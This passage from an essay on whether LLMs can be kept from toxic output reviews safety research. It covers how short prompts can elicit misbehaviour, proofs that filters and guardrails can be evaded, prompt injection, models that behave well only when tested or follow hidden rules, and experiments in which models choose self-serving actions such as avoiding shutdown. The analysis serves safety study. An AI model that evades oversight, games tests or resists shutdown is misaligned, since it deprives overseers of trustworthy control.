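where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output before anyone has seen the prompt, and I(X; Y) is the part of that uncertainty which the prompt removes. For a formal proof or a fully specified program, the ceiling is 1 if any output that passes the check counts as right. For a question of fact it may be lower, but looking things up can raise it. For creative writing it stays below 1, because the right output depends partly on taste, which no prompt can fully specify. Whether a joke is insulting probably belongs with taste, given how much readers disagree.

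The ceiling applies to any architecture, as Majumdar stresses, so a redesigned system would face it too, and presumably so would a human writer with the same instructions. A low ceiling also does not necessarily lead to harmful output. If a user asks for a poem about autumn, almost any wording would fit the request, yet nearly every poem a model might write is harmless.

### Words the user has already read

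The reply that a model can recover from its errors works less well for toxicity than for mathematics. If an assistant insults a user and apologizes in the next sentence, it is back on track, but the user has already read the insult. When text goes straight to the screen, the relevant figures in the table are those for a model that has never gone off track.

The model or a filter can still catch an insult in a draft. Suppose one sentence in a million is toxic and a reply has 50 sentences, so about one reply in 20,000 contains a toxic sentence. If a check of the finished draft catches 95 percent of these replies, only one in 400,000 reaches the user. This has the same effect as making toxic sentences twenty times rarer, but the user cannot see the first word until the whole reply has been checked.

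*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) starts from the same weakness, that a model cannot take back an early error on its own and may carry it through the rest of its reasoning. As a remedy, it proposes a training method it calls erasable reinforcement learning.

People are in much the same position, which is why they take more care over an angry letter than an angry remark. LeCun's objective-driven AI is in a similar position. His slides show a system that applies one world model repeatedly to predict the results of a sequence of actions. If each prediction can be slightly wrong, a long plan can drift from reality just as a long answer can. LeCun can reply that the system tests the predicted states against its guardrails before it acts, and can observe the world and replan afterwards. These are good replies, but they amount to checking a draft and recovering from errors, which LLMs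 can also do.

### Proofs that a bad prompt exists

Other arguments are offered as proofs that for any safeguard of a certain kind, some input gets around it. Even a sound proof of this sort doesn't establish how often the safeguard fails or how much effort it takes to make it fail. Any safe with a twelve-digit code has a number that opens it, but a thief who tried one number a second might need 32,000 years to find it. Majumdar makes a similar criticism of proofs that LLMs must sometimes state falsehoods, objecting that they don't show how much failure to expect on a given task.

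Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, come closest to putting a number on the cost. They treat a language model as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved one P₊:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad component before anyone has typed anything, and alignment training makes it small. A prompt changes the weights. If each sentence of some prompt multiplies the odds of the bad component by about exp(β), a prompt of

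(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences is enough to bring out the bad behavior. More exactly, Wolf and colleagues score behavior from −1 to 1, and a prompt of this length brings the model's average score to within ε of a level that the bad component never exceeds.

This result is worrying because the length of the prompt an attacker needs grows only logarithmically as the bad component becomes rarer. If α is one in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, a prompt of about five sentences is enough. If further training makes the bad component a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only one or two more sentences. Instructions in the system prompt help more, since the attack must grow in proportion to their length. Having the model write ten drafts and delivering the best one adds only about half a sentence to the attack. In an experiment with a Llama 2 chat model, Wolf and colleagues found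 that about three sentences were enough to change its behavior.

They also conjecture that alignment training may make bad behavior rarer but easier to bring out on purpose. They estimated that β was about five times smaller in a model without alignment training.

The proof depends on two strong assumptions: the bad component must stay bad whatever the prompt, and it must remain distinguishable from the good one with each further sentence. Nobody can extract such components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a copy of the model fine-tuned to behave badly in place of the bad component. The theorem also does not cover behavior that training has removed, as Orgad and colleagues attempted to do by deleting parameters. It concerns someone searching for a prompt that produces the bad behavior, and an ordinary user may never type anything like that prompt. The theorem therefore supports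 premise 3 for determined attackers, but not for everyday use.

The proof doesn't require the model to write one token at a time. A system that composed a whole reply at once would be just as vulnerable if its possible replies formed such a mixture.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that there can be an LLM whose harmful prompts no external filter can distinguish from innocent ones, if the filter runs much faster than the LLM and cannot look inside it. The proof assumes, as some cryptography does, that certain puzzles take a set amount of computation to solve, however clever the solver. A harmful request can be hidden in a puzzle that the LLM has enough computation to solve but the filter does not. A second theorem, on output filters, shows that for every LLM there could be another whose harmful answers no efficient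 filter can distinguish from the first one's answers, even if the filter has more computing power than the LLM.

Ball and colleagues admit that the LLM in their first proof may behave in a contrived way. They argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until someone used them, citing a 2016 theft of over 60 million dollars from a program on the Ethereum network. This is a reasonable warning, but it doesn't show that any existing LLM behaves like the one in the proof.

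More important for toxicity, they note that output filters are trivial to build where it is easy to judge whether an answer is harmful, as it usually is with an open insult. Their example of a hard case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients, which is closer to bias in civil language. The theorem therefore gives little support to the claim that LLMs will keep insulting people, but more to the worry about harms that nobody notices in a single answer.

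Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to come from inside the system, because intelligence cannot be separated from judgment. This is an objection to relying on filters alone, and it leaves room for alignment training and probes inside the model. It also counts against some redesigns, such as the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. That system would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own, and could guard more dangerous systems. Ball and colleagues answer that a guard weaker than the system it watches can miss harmful prompts, and that an equally capable guard would leave little reason to use the untrusted system.

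Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the most sweeping claim. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, he argues that for any finite set of guardrails, there is a prompt that makes the AI disregard them. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) derives this from Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. A later version of the paper appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy*.

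The proof uses a form of Gödel's theorem due to the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Some texts have no description much shorter than themselves, so only a long program can print them. But for any fixed checker, there is a number n so large that the checker can never prove, of any particular text, that every program printing it is longer than n. If it could, a program shorter than n could search all possible proofs until it found one of these and then print the text, which would contradict the proof. Vassilev applies this reasoning to the set of prompts that a policy forbids, and concludes that some forbidden prompts will evade any policy.

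Vassilev's conclusion does not follow. The theorem limits what a checker can prove about how far a prompt can be compressed, not whether it can recognize that the prompt is harmful. A filter may be unable to prove that a threat has no shorter description and still recognize it as a threat. The general claim that any finite set of rules can be bypassed is also false, because a guardrail that blocks every prompt is a finite set of rules and nothing gets past it. Such a guardrail is useless, but a valid proof would have to use the fact that real guardrails let useful requests through, and Vassilev's does not. He may still be right in practice, because language is ambiguous and attackers keep finding new wordings, but those are observations from experience that the theorem does not strengthen.

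Vassilev presents his result as true of every kind of AI, present or future, and compares the limits of AI to those of people. If he were right, some attack would also defeat LeCun's built-in constraints. His practical advice is only to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails, limit the damage, and aim for a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers’ resources". An added safeguard could meet that standard even though a successful attack exists.

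### Whose words a model is reading

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that LLMs cannot reliably distinguish the user's words, their own and those of a web page, because all three reach the model as one stream of text. Some safeguards depend on this distinction. For example, a developer may tell an assistant to follow the system prompt and ignore any instructions it finds on a web page, but this works only if the assistant can distinguish the two.

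Unlike the formula and the existence proofs, this argument depends on a difference between LLMs and people. Ye and colleagues point out that we easily distinguish our own thoughts from someone else's speech because the two arrive through different channels. People fall for forged letters, but they rarely mistake a letter for their own thoughts.

A redesigned system could perhaps keep the channels apart too, but this would not require giving up autoregressive generation. A model could in principle receive instructions and outside material through separate inputs and still write one token at a time. A system that composed its replies all at once would still have the problem if it read everything as a single text. The finding is also about existing models, and developers may be able to train later ones to track the source of a text more reliably. The finding supports changing how models take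 in text, whereas LeCun's formula is meant to support changing how they generate it.

### What testing cannot rule out

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that no test can establish that an LLM is aligned, because researchers can observe it in only a few of the endless situations it could face. In his example, a model might have learned to tell humans the truth, or to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lie. Everything researchers could observe before that date fits both rules equally well. The date has passed, but the argument works with any later date. Arvan thinks studying a model's inner workings does not help either, because that evidence also comes from a small sample of situations.

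The same reasoning applies equally to people, redesigned AIs and even bridges that have never collapsed. A cashier who has been honest for twenty years may be following the rule "be honest until next Tuesday", and nothing in the record excludes it. Philosophers call this the problem of induction. In practice, we trust the cashier because a rule with an arbitrary date is much less plausible than one without. Similarly, there is no obvious reason for a model to learn such a rule if training never rewards it for tracking the date. Behaving well always and behaving well only until gaining power would also require different mechanisms, since the second requires a model to track whether it has gained power. Researchers might one day be able to find that mechanism inside a network, even if the model's behavior doesn't reveal it.

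Arvan makes a stronger point when he adds that LLMs can tell when someone is testing them. Training and testing could easily reward the rule "behave well when this looks like a test", so the rule is not arbitrary. This gives developers a specific reason to doubt test results, regardless of the number of possible situations. They can make tests more realistic and monitor real use, but neither removes the doubt entirely.

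Arvan's example depends on a single failure from which nobody can recover, whereas a developer can count toxic replies in real use and correct the model. Premise 3 is a claim about a rate, and a random sample of conversations can put an upper limit on that rate if later conversations resemble the sample. Such evidence is enough for toxicity, though it could never prove that a model will not lie on some future date.

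*The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that a safety-critical AI system is logically impossible, because engineers must be able to list all the conditions in which a safety-critical system will be used, and AI by definition works in conditions that nobody can list in full. This argument would rule out LeCun's system as well as every LLM. A human surgeon would also fail this standard, since nobody can list everything that may happen in an operating room. One response the paper considers is to limit a system's abilities until engineers can verify its safety. That would make the system less general but wouldn't require building it on different principles.

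*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that nobody can fully verify a general AI, and that a more capable supervisor would not help, because someone would then have to verify the supervisor. Again, the argument covers all designs. It relies partly on Rice's theorem, by which no single procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behavior has a given property. But the theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. Engineers do prove properties of particular programs, especially ones written to make this easy. A system with a few explicit constraints might be easier to verify than a network with billions of parameters, which would be an advantage of redesign, though a smaller one for toxicity, which is hard to define.

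Arvan himself proposes treating AI as we treat people, with police, military and social practices that reward good behavior and deter bad. Shops also employ cashiers whose honesty nobody has verified, but they use cameras, count the till and can dismiss thieves. A company that runs an LLM can likewise monitor its output, restrict what it can access and withdraw it if it misbehaves, all of which are safeguards added from outside.

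## Changing what a model learns in pretraining

Developers can also try to make a model safer by changing the text it learns from in pretraining. This is the mildest redesign proposed for LLMs, because the model keeps its architecture and still writes one token at a time, and developers can still apply post-training and filters.

Changing the pretraining data is still a fundamental redesign, because it changes what the system learns from and usually means training a new model from scratch. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end Nvidia chips for each of several models that were small by commercial standards. If better data made LLMs safe enough, companies could accept the case for redesign and keep selling autoregressive LLMs. The case for a new architecture would be stronger if better data did not help, because the cheapest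 redesign would have failed.

### Removing, rewriting and tagging

The simplest method is to remove toxic text, as the makers of C4 tried to do with a list of about 400 forbidden words. This also discards everything else on the page. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to keep that information. Classifiers scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5, and a language model rewrote those scoring 1 to 3 to explain why their subject was sensitive. One page, about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains the racism behind it. Pages scoring 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant politely refuses a harmful request. The researchers also turned these dialogues into short essays on the ethics involved, which they call moral education.

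Tagging keeps harmful text in the training data but marks it. Maini and colleagues inserted a special warning token at 5 percent of the positions throughout each harmful passage, so the model learned to predict the token in harmful text. When the trained model writes, the software extends several drafts in parallel. At each step, it drops the half in which the warning token is most likely to come next and continues with the most probable of the remaining drafts.

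After ordinary safety training, all the researchers' 1.7-billion-parameter models refused almost every harmful request. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on school math problems and repeated the requests. Such fine-tuning tends to weaken refusals even though the problems are harmless.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after the math problems |
|---|---|
| Unchanged web text | 38.8% |
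| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus tags and the selection of drafts | about 8.4% |

Removal alone made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen harmful text cannot learn how to respond to it. The difference was five percentage points, which is small for a comparison of two training runs. Keeping only the pages scored 0 also removed much text that was merely sensitive, so lost general knowledge may have contributed. But *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. With ordinary sampling, models pretrained only on safe pages completed harmful prompts more often than models that had also seen rewritten pages and refusals. The two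 teams overlap and used the same data, so this is not an independent confirmation.

The results with the tags give some support to premise 2, that later fixes leave in place what a model learned in pretraining. When Maini and colleagues introduced the tags only during fine-tuning, about 30 percent of the harmful requests succeeded after the math problems, almost four times as many as when the model learned the tags in pretraining.

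### When some toxic data helps

The requests in these tests ranged from harassment to malware. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied toxic language itself in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with one billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They varied the share of 4chan posts from 0 to 25 percent and kept the amount of clean text the same.

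They expected the abuse to help because of the way networks store concepts. A network represents more concepts than its internal state has dimensions, so some concepts have to share directions. Li, Chen and colleagues measure how entangled concept i is by its largest overlap with any other concept j:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

Here vᵢ is a vector of length 1 pointing in the direction of the concept. If E is 0, the concept's direction doesn't overlap with any other, and if E is 1, it coincides with another. Suppose the direction for toxicity overlaps by 0.8 with the direction for religion. Steering that removes one unit of toxicity then also removes 0.8 units of religion, and the model's output drifts off topic. In a toy network, concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and adding examples made them less entangled. The language models showed the same pattern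 weakly, since probes detected toxic text slightly more accurately in the model trained on 4chan data.

The researchers then tried several ways of detoxifying each model. The table gives Perspective's toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for continuations of openings from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Treatment | C4 only | 10 percent 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to avoid toxic content | 31.0 | 24.8 |
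| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Before treatment, the model trained on 4chan was much more toxic than the other model, but after every treatment it was less toxic. Strong steering is not quite a fair comparison, because it nearly doubled the 4chan model's perplexity on ordinary web text and raised the other's by only about a third. DPO is a fairer comparison and closer to what companies do. After DPO, the two models predicted text about equally well, but the 4chan model was less than half as toxic as the other. Steering became less effective again when 4chan made up more than 10 percent of the training data.

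It is unclear what companies should conclude, because either the share or the total amount of abuse could be what matters. Ten percent is 33 to 50 times the share of hate and violence that Mendu and colleagues found in ordinary web collections. But the 4chan posts came to only about two billion tokens, whereas a ten-trillion-token collection would contain at least 20 billion tokens of hate and violence. If the amount matters, large unfiltered collections already contain more than enough abuse for a model to learn what abuse is. If the share matters, developers would have to add some, and most would probably be reluctant to explain that to the public.

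### Knowledge that a model never acquires

Removal works much better for dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on web text after removing biology that might help someone build a weapon. The researchers flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list of technical terms. Their stricter filter deleted all flagged documents, about 8 percent of the collection. A milder version had a classifier review the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones.

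O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. On questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone, accuracy fell from 43 percent to about 34 percent, where random guessing would give 25. General knowledge and common sense barely declined. The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on 300 million tokens of the missing biology. The filtered models resisted through 10,000 steps, whereas attackers had undone earlier safeguards for downloadable models within a few hundred. Ten thousand steps still takes little computing. The researchers suggest that the main obstacle for an attacker would be collecting good training text, since the dataset and test questions they used had cost over 200,000 dollars to make.

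Filtering stops protecting once someone supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered the biology questions well when given a passage that contained the answer. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself, although an attacker who can search the web already gains less from the model.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In their strictest version, a blank marker replaces each medical token, and the model isn't trained to predict the marker. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, then predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with a thirtieth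 of the computing power. Both methods worked better on larger models.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Ignorance protects a model that has never read about pathogens, but not one that has never read abuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference is between knowledge and what they call propensities, which are dispositions such as a tendency to insult people or to go along with harmful requests. A laboratory protocol consists of precise facts found in few documents, so a model that has not read them cannot work them out. An insult requires no precise facts, so a model that knows the word "stupid" and the name of a group can write one without having read any.

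They tested this idea on the filtered model from Maini and colleagues. It was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than the unfiltered model, and considerably easier to corrupt with a prompt containing several examples of harmful answers. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal activity when the model deals with harmful requests, protected both models well. For this disposition, a later fix worked better than filtering the data, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the redesign argument.

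Rathi and Radford explain why a model trained on filtered data can still learn to refuse medical questions but has trouble learning to refuse toxic content. After some refusal training, their model trained without medical tokens declined medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, and did not become noticeably more likely to refuse other questions. It only had to detect unfamiliar words. Toxic sentences give no such signal, because they consist largely of words that also occur in harmless text. For example, "They're lovely people, but you wouldn't want one as your boss" contains nothing unfamiliar to a model trained on clean text.

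So a model needs to see some examples of abuse to recognize it, and a clear internal representation of abuse makes it easier to steer the model away from it. Both findings are about how a model tends to behave, and neither suggests that it should also be trained on instructions for making a nerve agent.

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows that knowledge and disposition cannot always be separated, using a small artificial world of drugs and their effects. The statement "drug B leads to heart failure" counts as a useful warning, but naming drug B to someone who wants to cause heart failure counts as harmful. The researchers removed every harmful text from the training data and kept the warnings. The model still learned the fact and could use it to answer harmful requests. Jailbreaks that supplied the start of the reply succeeded 31 percent of the time, and after harmless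 fine-tuning 43 percent of the harmful requests succeeded. Removing every mention of a bad effect prevented nearly all of these harmful answers, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73 to 54 percent.

O'Brien and colleagues avoided such a loss, probably because dangerous biology makes up a small part of the web, whereas bad effects made up much of the artificial world. Toxicity is more like the bad effects, because a filter that removed everything a model could use to compose an insult would have to remove a large part of ordinary language.

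### Examples of good conduct

To shape dispositions, developers can also add text that shows the behavior they want. Tice and colleagues tested this with text about AI. They gave models dilemmas with two possible actions, including a misaligned one that served the AI's own interests, for example by avoiding shutdown. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data lowered this to 31 percent. Adding invented documents to the unfiltered data, in which an AI faces such a choice and acts well, lowered it to 9 percent. These documents made up about 1 percent of the total.

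The improvement extended to questions for which the researchers had written no documents, where the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent. It also largely persisted after post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained with the added documents chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Scores on tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points on average.

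Tice and colleagues also got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in an extra billion tokens of training at the end. After post-training, this version chose the misaligned action 15 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for the model that had seen such documents throughout. A company could do this to a model it already has, so the distinction between a redesign and a later fix is less sharp than the argument requires.

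However, choosing between two written options is a weak test of how a model behaves, and Tice and colleagues' approach did not prevent emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. They also did not train their models to reason before answering. When OpenAI did so in similar experiments, the effects tended to disappear.

Li, Tang and colleagues split the pretraining text into segments of up to about 100 words and insert a short verdict after each, either "safe" or "unsafe" with the type of harm. The model learns to write these verdicts into its own replies and to stop after an "unsafe", so it can interrupt a harmful answer partway through, which LeCun's formula assumes it cannot do. After attackers fine-tuned a version with 1.7 billion parameters on harmful answers, it complied with 7 percent of harmful requests, while an ordinary model and the one from Maini and colleagues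 complied with over 75 percent.

This method works only while the provider controls the model, because the provider has to mix a few safety examples into the attacker's data and prompt the model to begin with a verdict. Without these two measures, compliance rose from 7 to almost 80 percent. The method could therefore help a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers, but it offers little protection once anyone can download the parameters.

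### Rebuilding the whole corpus

In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, published in November 2025, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues go much further. They propose that developers rewrite the entire training text so that a model acquires its knowledge and values together. They compare current LLMs to early nuclear reactors, whose unsafe designs depended on external safety devices. After Chernobyl, engineers put much more effort into reactors that are safe by design.

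In the rewritten text, a single narrator would experience everything. A novel would begin with something like "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*", and a lesson on forestry would come from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the land. The narrator would take part in conversations instead of observing them. Material would progress from simple to difficult, with definitions of honesty before dilemmas in journalism or medicine. Aydin and colleagues hope that, because the model would learn every fact through this narrator, an attacker could not remove the model's values while keeping its skills.

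They report no experiments, and their central hope is doubtful. A model that reads *Moby Dick* through a narrator still has to predict Melville's words, and would have to predict a bigot's words in the same way. Wolf and colleagues' description of a model as a mixture of good and bad components might therefore still apply, with the narrator as one more component. One could test the idea by fine-tuning such a model to behave badly and measuring how much ability it loses, since no loss would show that its values and skills were separable.

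The evidence on timing is also mixed. Aydin and colleagues want a commitment to values from the first token. Sam and colleagues varied when the same safety material entered pretraining. With ordinary sampling, models were usually safest when the first 20 to 60 percent of training used only safe pages. Introducing the safety material from the start worked best when tags steered the output, and it separated safe from harmful text more clearly inside the model. These results give some support to planning the order of training material, but less to the idea that values must come first.

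An existing LLM would have to rewrite the training text because there is too much to rewrite by hand. Aydin and colleagues argue that this LLM is safe enough for the task because no attacker interferes with it, and that its values would be more firmly embedded in a model trained on the rewritten text. Its prejudices would presumably be more firmly embedded too. If it rates speakers of African American English as less intelligent, it could spread that judgment through trillions of tokens of otherwise kind text. The developer would also have to choose one set of values before training begins, and customers who want a neutral base for their own products may not like that choice.

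### Practice and scale

Developers currently do far less than this. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of Beam, an LLM, filtered sexual and other unsuitable content and sensitive personal data out of the pretraining text. They then trained a separate model for safety and combined what it had learned with the skills of another model. Filters aimed at individual harms are still only planned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers share filters for material such as weapons protocols, which no developer benefits from including. Such filters are easier to agree on than a shared filter for toxicity.

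Removing data may also hurt models' performance more as they grow. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied filters for low-quality text and found that with enough computing power, training without a filter may work best, because large models run short of data and can learn even from poor pages. The finding does not directly concern abuse, but it gives companies a reason to prefer rewriting and tagging to deletion.

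None of these experiments used a model of commercial size. The largest models, used in the experiments on biology and on the conduct of AI, had 6.9 billion parameters, about a twenty-fifth as many as GPT-3. The experiments on toxic language used models with one billion, and those on harmful requests used models with at most four billion. Rathi and Radford's filtering became more effective in larger models, whereas Li, Tang and colleagues found that larger models learned to recognize unsafe text better from post-training alone, although a gap remained at four billion parameters. If both trends continue, changing the pretraining data will matter more for keeping dangerous knowledge out of LLMs than for preventing toxic language.

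## Architectures meant to be safe by design

LeCun thinks the fault lies in how language models write one token at a time, which training on better text does not change. His alternative, objective-driven AI, is the best-known proposal supporting premise 4, the claim that a system built differently would avoid toxic output. Other researchers want systems that estimate the probability of harm, prove that a plan is safe, follow explicit rules, or keep instructions separate from data.

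### How objective-driven AI chooses an action

Objective-driven AI uses a world model to predict the result of each possible action. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss how a machine could learn such a model from video. LeCun's answer is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which he proposed in 2022. An encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers, and a predictor estimates the list for the next image. Training reduces the difference between the predicted list and the one the encoder computes when that image arrives. The system doesn't have to reproduce the image, so it can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact shape of the steam over a pan. LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules. Training must also prevent "collapse", in which the encoder gives every image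 the same list, making prediction trivially easy.

To act, the system first estimates the present state. A planner then proposes sequences of actions, and the world model predicts the states each would lead to. A task cost measures how far the last state is from the goal, while guardrails check every state on the way. In the notation of Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Shield*, slightly simplified, the system solves this problem:

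minimize C(sₙ) over all sequences a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁

subject to gⱼ(sₜ) ≥ 0 for every guardrail j and every step t = 1, …, n,

where sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

Here s₀ is the estimated current state, aₜ the action at step t, f the world model, and sₜ the state it predicts after t actions. C is the task cost. Each function gⱼ is zero or positive when a state respects guardrail j and negative when it doesn't.

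LeCun's example is a kitchen robot holding a knife. Suppose it has to take the knife to the sink while someone is cooking, and the guardrail requires the blade to stay at least 50 centimeters from any person. Then g(s) is the distance in meters between the blade and the nearest person, minus 0.5.

| Plan | Task cost (seconds) | Closest the blade comes to a person | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the kitchen | 4 | 0.2 m | no |
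| Around the table | 7 | 0.9 m | yes |
| Wait until the person leaves | 30 | 2.0 m | yes |

The robot goes around the table, because that is the cheapest plan the guardrail allows.

LeCun later called guardrails constraints on a podcast, but his Harvard slides describe them as "immutable" cost terms, which the system minimizes together with the task cost. Suppose the robot instead adds to its task cost a penalty of 5 for every meter by which the blade comes too close. The direct route brings the blade 0.3 meters too close, so it costs 4 + 5 × 0.3 = 5.5. This is less than the 7 for going around the table, so the robot carries the knife past the cook at a distance of 20 centimeters. A penalty above 10 per meter would prevent this, but a more urgent task could outweigh that too. Kim and colleagues point out that finite penalties do not guarantee that a system respects its constraints, so any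 claim of safety by construction requires guardrails that are constraints rather than cost terms.

Engineers already use this procedure under the name model predictive control, as the slides acknowledge. They often write the equations of motion themselves, whereas LeCun wants the system to learn them. He also wants it to plan at several levels at once, each with its own guardrails. In his example of a trip from New York University to Paris, the top level plans to reach the airport and a lower level plans to go down to the street and find a taxi.

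LeCun contrasts this with LLMs, which he says do no search in their pure form. He grants that in some systems an LLM writes many candidates and a second network picks the best, but he calls this a very primitive kind of search. The difference may be smaller than he suggests. A common planner for world models, the cross-entropy method, also generates candidates at random and selects the best, though it repeats this many times, generating each new round near the best candidates from the last. An LLM with a filter mainly lacks the prediction of what happens next. This matters when the system acts in the world, and Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports LeCun's warning that agents unable to predict the consequences of their actions might be dangerous.

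### A knife and a joke

The knife rule works because anyone can check a distance with a tape measure. But a JEPA does not supply the distance directly. Its lists of numbers are unlabeled, so Kim and colleagues had to train two more networks to read physical quantities from them. They used data with known answers to train one network for the vehicle's movement and another for the unsafe areas in the camera image.

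Now suppose someone asks a chatbot for a joke about a religious group. The action is the text of the joke, the task cost is low if the joke is funny, and the guardrail requires that it not demean the group. In the same form as before,

g(s) = 0.01 − P(the joke demeans the group)

allows only jokes with at most a 1 percent probability of being demeaning. Nobody can write down this probability as a formula, so developers would have to train a function on labelled jokes, with the same disputes over labels as in any toxicity classifier. Developers could instead write an exact rule against all jokes about religious groups, but it would also forbid the gentle ones that members tell about themselves.

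A strict search for the best joke can turn a fairly good guardrail into a poor one. Suppose the planner considers 1,000 jokes, half of them demeaning, and the guardrail passes all the harmless ones but also wrongly passes 2 percent of the demeaning ones. That leaves 500 harmless jokes and ten demeaning ones. If all are equally likely to have the lowest task cost, the chosen joke is demeaning about 2 percent of the time. But if demeaning jokes score as funnier, and each is ten times as likely to be chosen as a harmless one, the figure rises to 100 in 600, or one in six. An LLM that writes many drafts and picks the funniest has the same problem, so this is no reason to prefer an LLM.

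A JEPA may also discard the wording that makes a sentence insulting. Calling a woman's account of sexism a "tantrum" instead of a "complaint" changes one word and little of what the sentence reports. A representation built to drop unpredictable detail could encode the two sentences almost identically, and then no guardrail computed from it could tell them apart. This would depend on the training, which could be set up to preserve tone. But an objective-driven chatbot would also need a component to turn its abstract plan into words, and a guardrail that checked only the plan would miss an insult added at that stage.

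Prediction could help with harms that build up over a conversation. For example, a tutor may become a little more sarcastic with each answer until a pupil gives up, though no single answer breaks a rule. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) argues that developers should define safety over whole interactions, as roboticists do. A roboticist specifies a safe set of all the states the robot is allowed to be in, and tries to prove that a robot that starts in the set never leaves it. A separate shield checks each action before the robot takes it and replaces any action that would lead out of the set.

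Ramnauth and colleagues built a version of this for conversation. One model proposes a reply, and an observer model checks it against written constraints and can have it rewritten or steer the conversation elsewhere. They used the system for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools. It gives no absolute guarantee because, they say, the state of a conversation is uncertain and social norms are hard to turn into something a machine can check. They also added it to existing models without retraining them, so developers can borrow a good deal from robotics without giving up LLMs.

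### What "safe by construction" guarantees

In VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*, LeCun says of JEPA-based systems that "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". This cannot be literally true, since any system can fail at its task. A more defensible claim is that the system never chooses a plan that its own world model predicts will break its guardrails. The construction guarantees this if the guardrails are strict constraints and the software has no bugs. An LLM has no comparable guarantee unless someone adds a check.

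Safety in the real world also requires that the predictions be accurate enough, that the guardrails express what people actually want, and that at least one acceptable action always exist. A truck that is already skidding may have no safe option left. A chatbot can nearly always decline, although doing so too readily would lead to over-refusal.

A guardrail can work with inaccurate predictions if engineers know how large the errors can be. For example, if the predicted distance between the knife and the cook is never off by more than 10 centimeters, requiring a predicted distance of at least 60 centimeters guarantees an actual distance of at least 50. In LeCun's slides, the planner can partly account for prediction errors by preparing for the worst of several plausible futures. But the world model also generates those futures, so if it has never learned that a child might run in, the planner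 won't prepare for that.

The world model's errors are also larger for the plans that the planner rates highest. A plan can be rated highly because it is good or because the world model is wrong about it, and a longer search finds more plans that the model is wrong about. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this on three published world models in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* by carrying out the planner's current plan after every round of search. In a simulated task of moving through a door between two rooms, the plans worked for 56 percent of the problems after 11 rounds but only 39 percent after 30, even though the world model's predicted results kept improving. In one robot-arm problem, the final plan dropped a cube far from its target.

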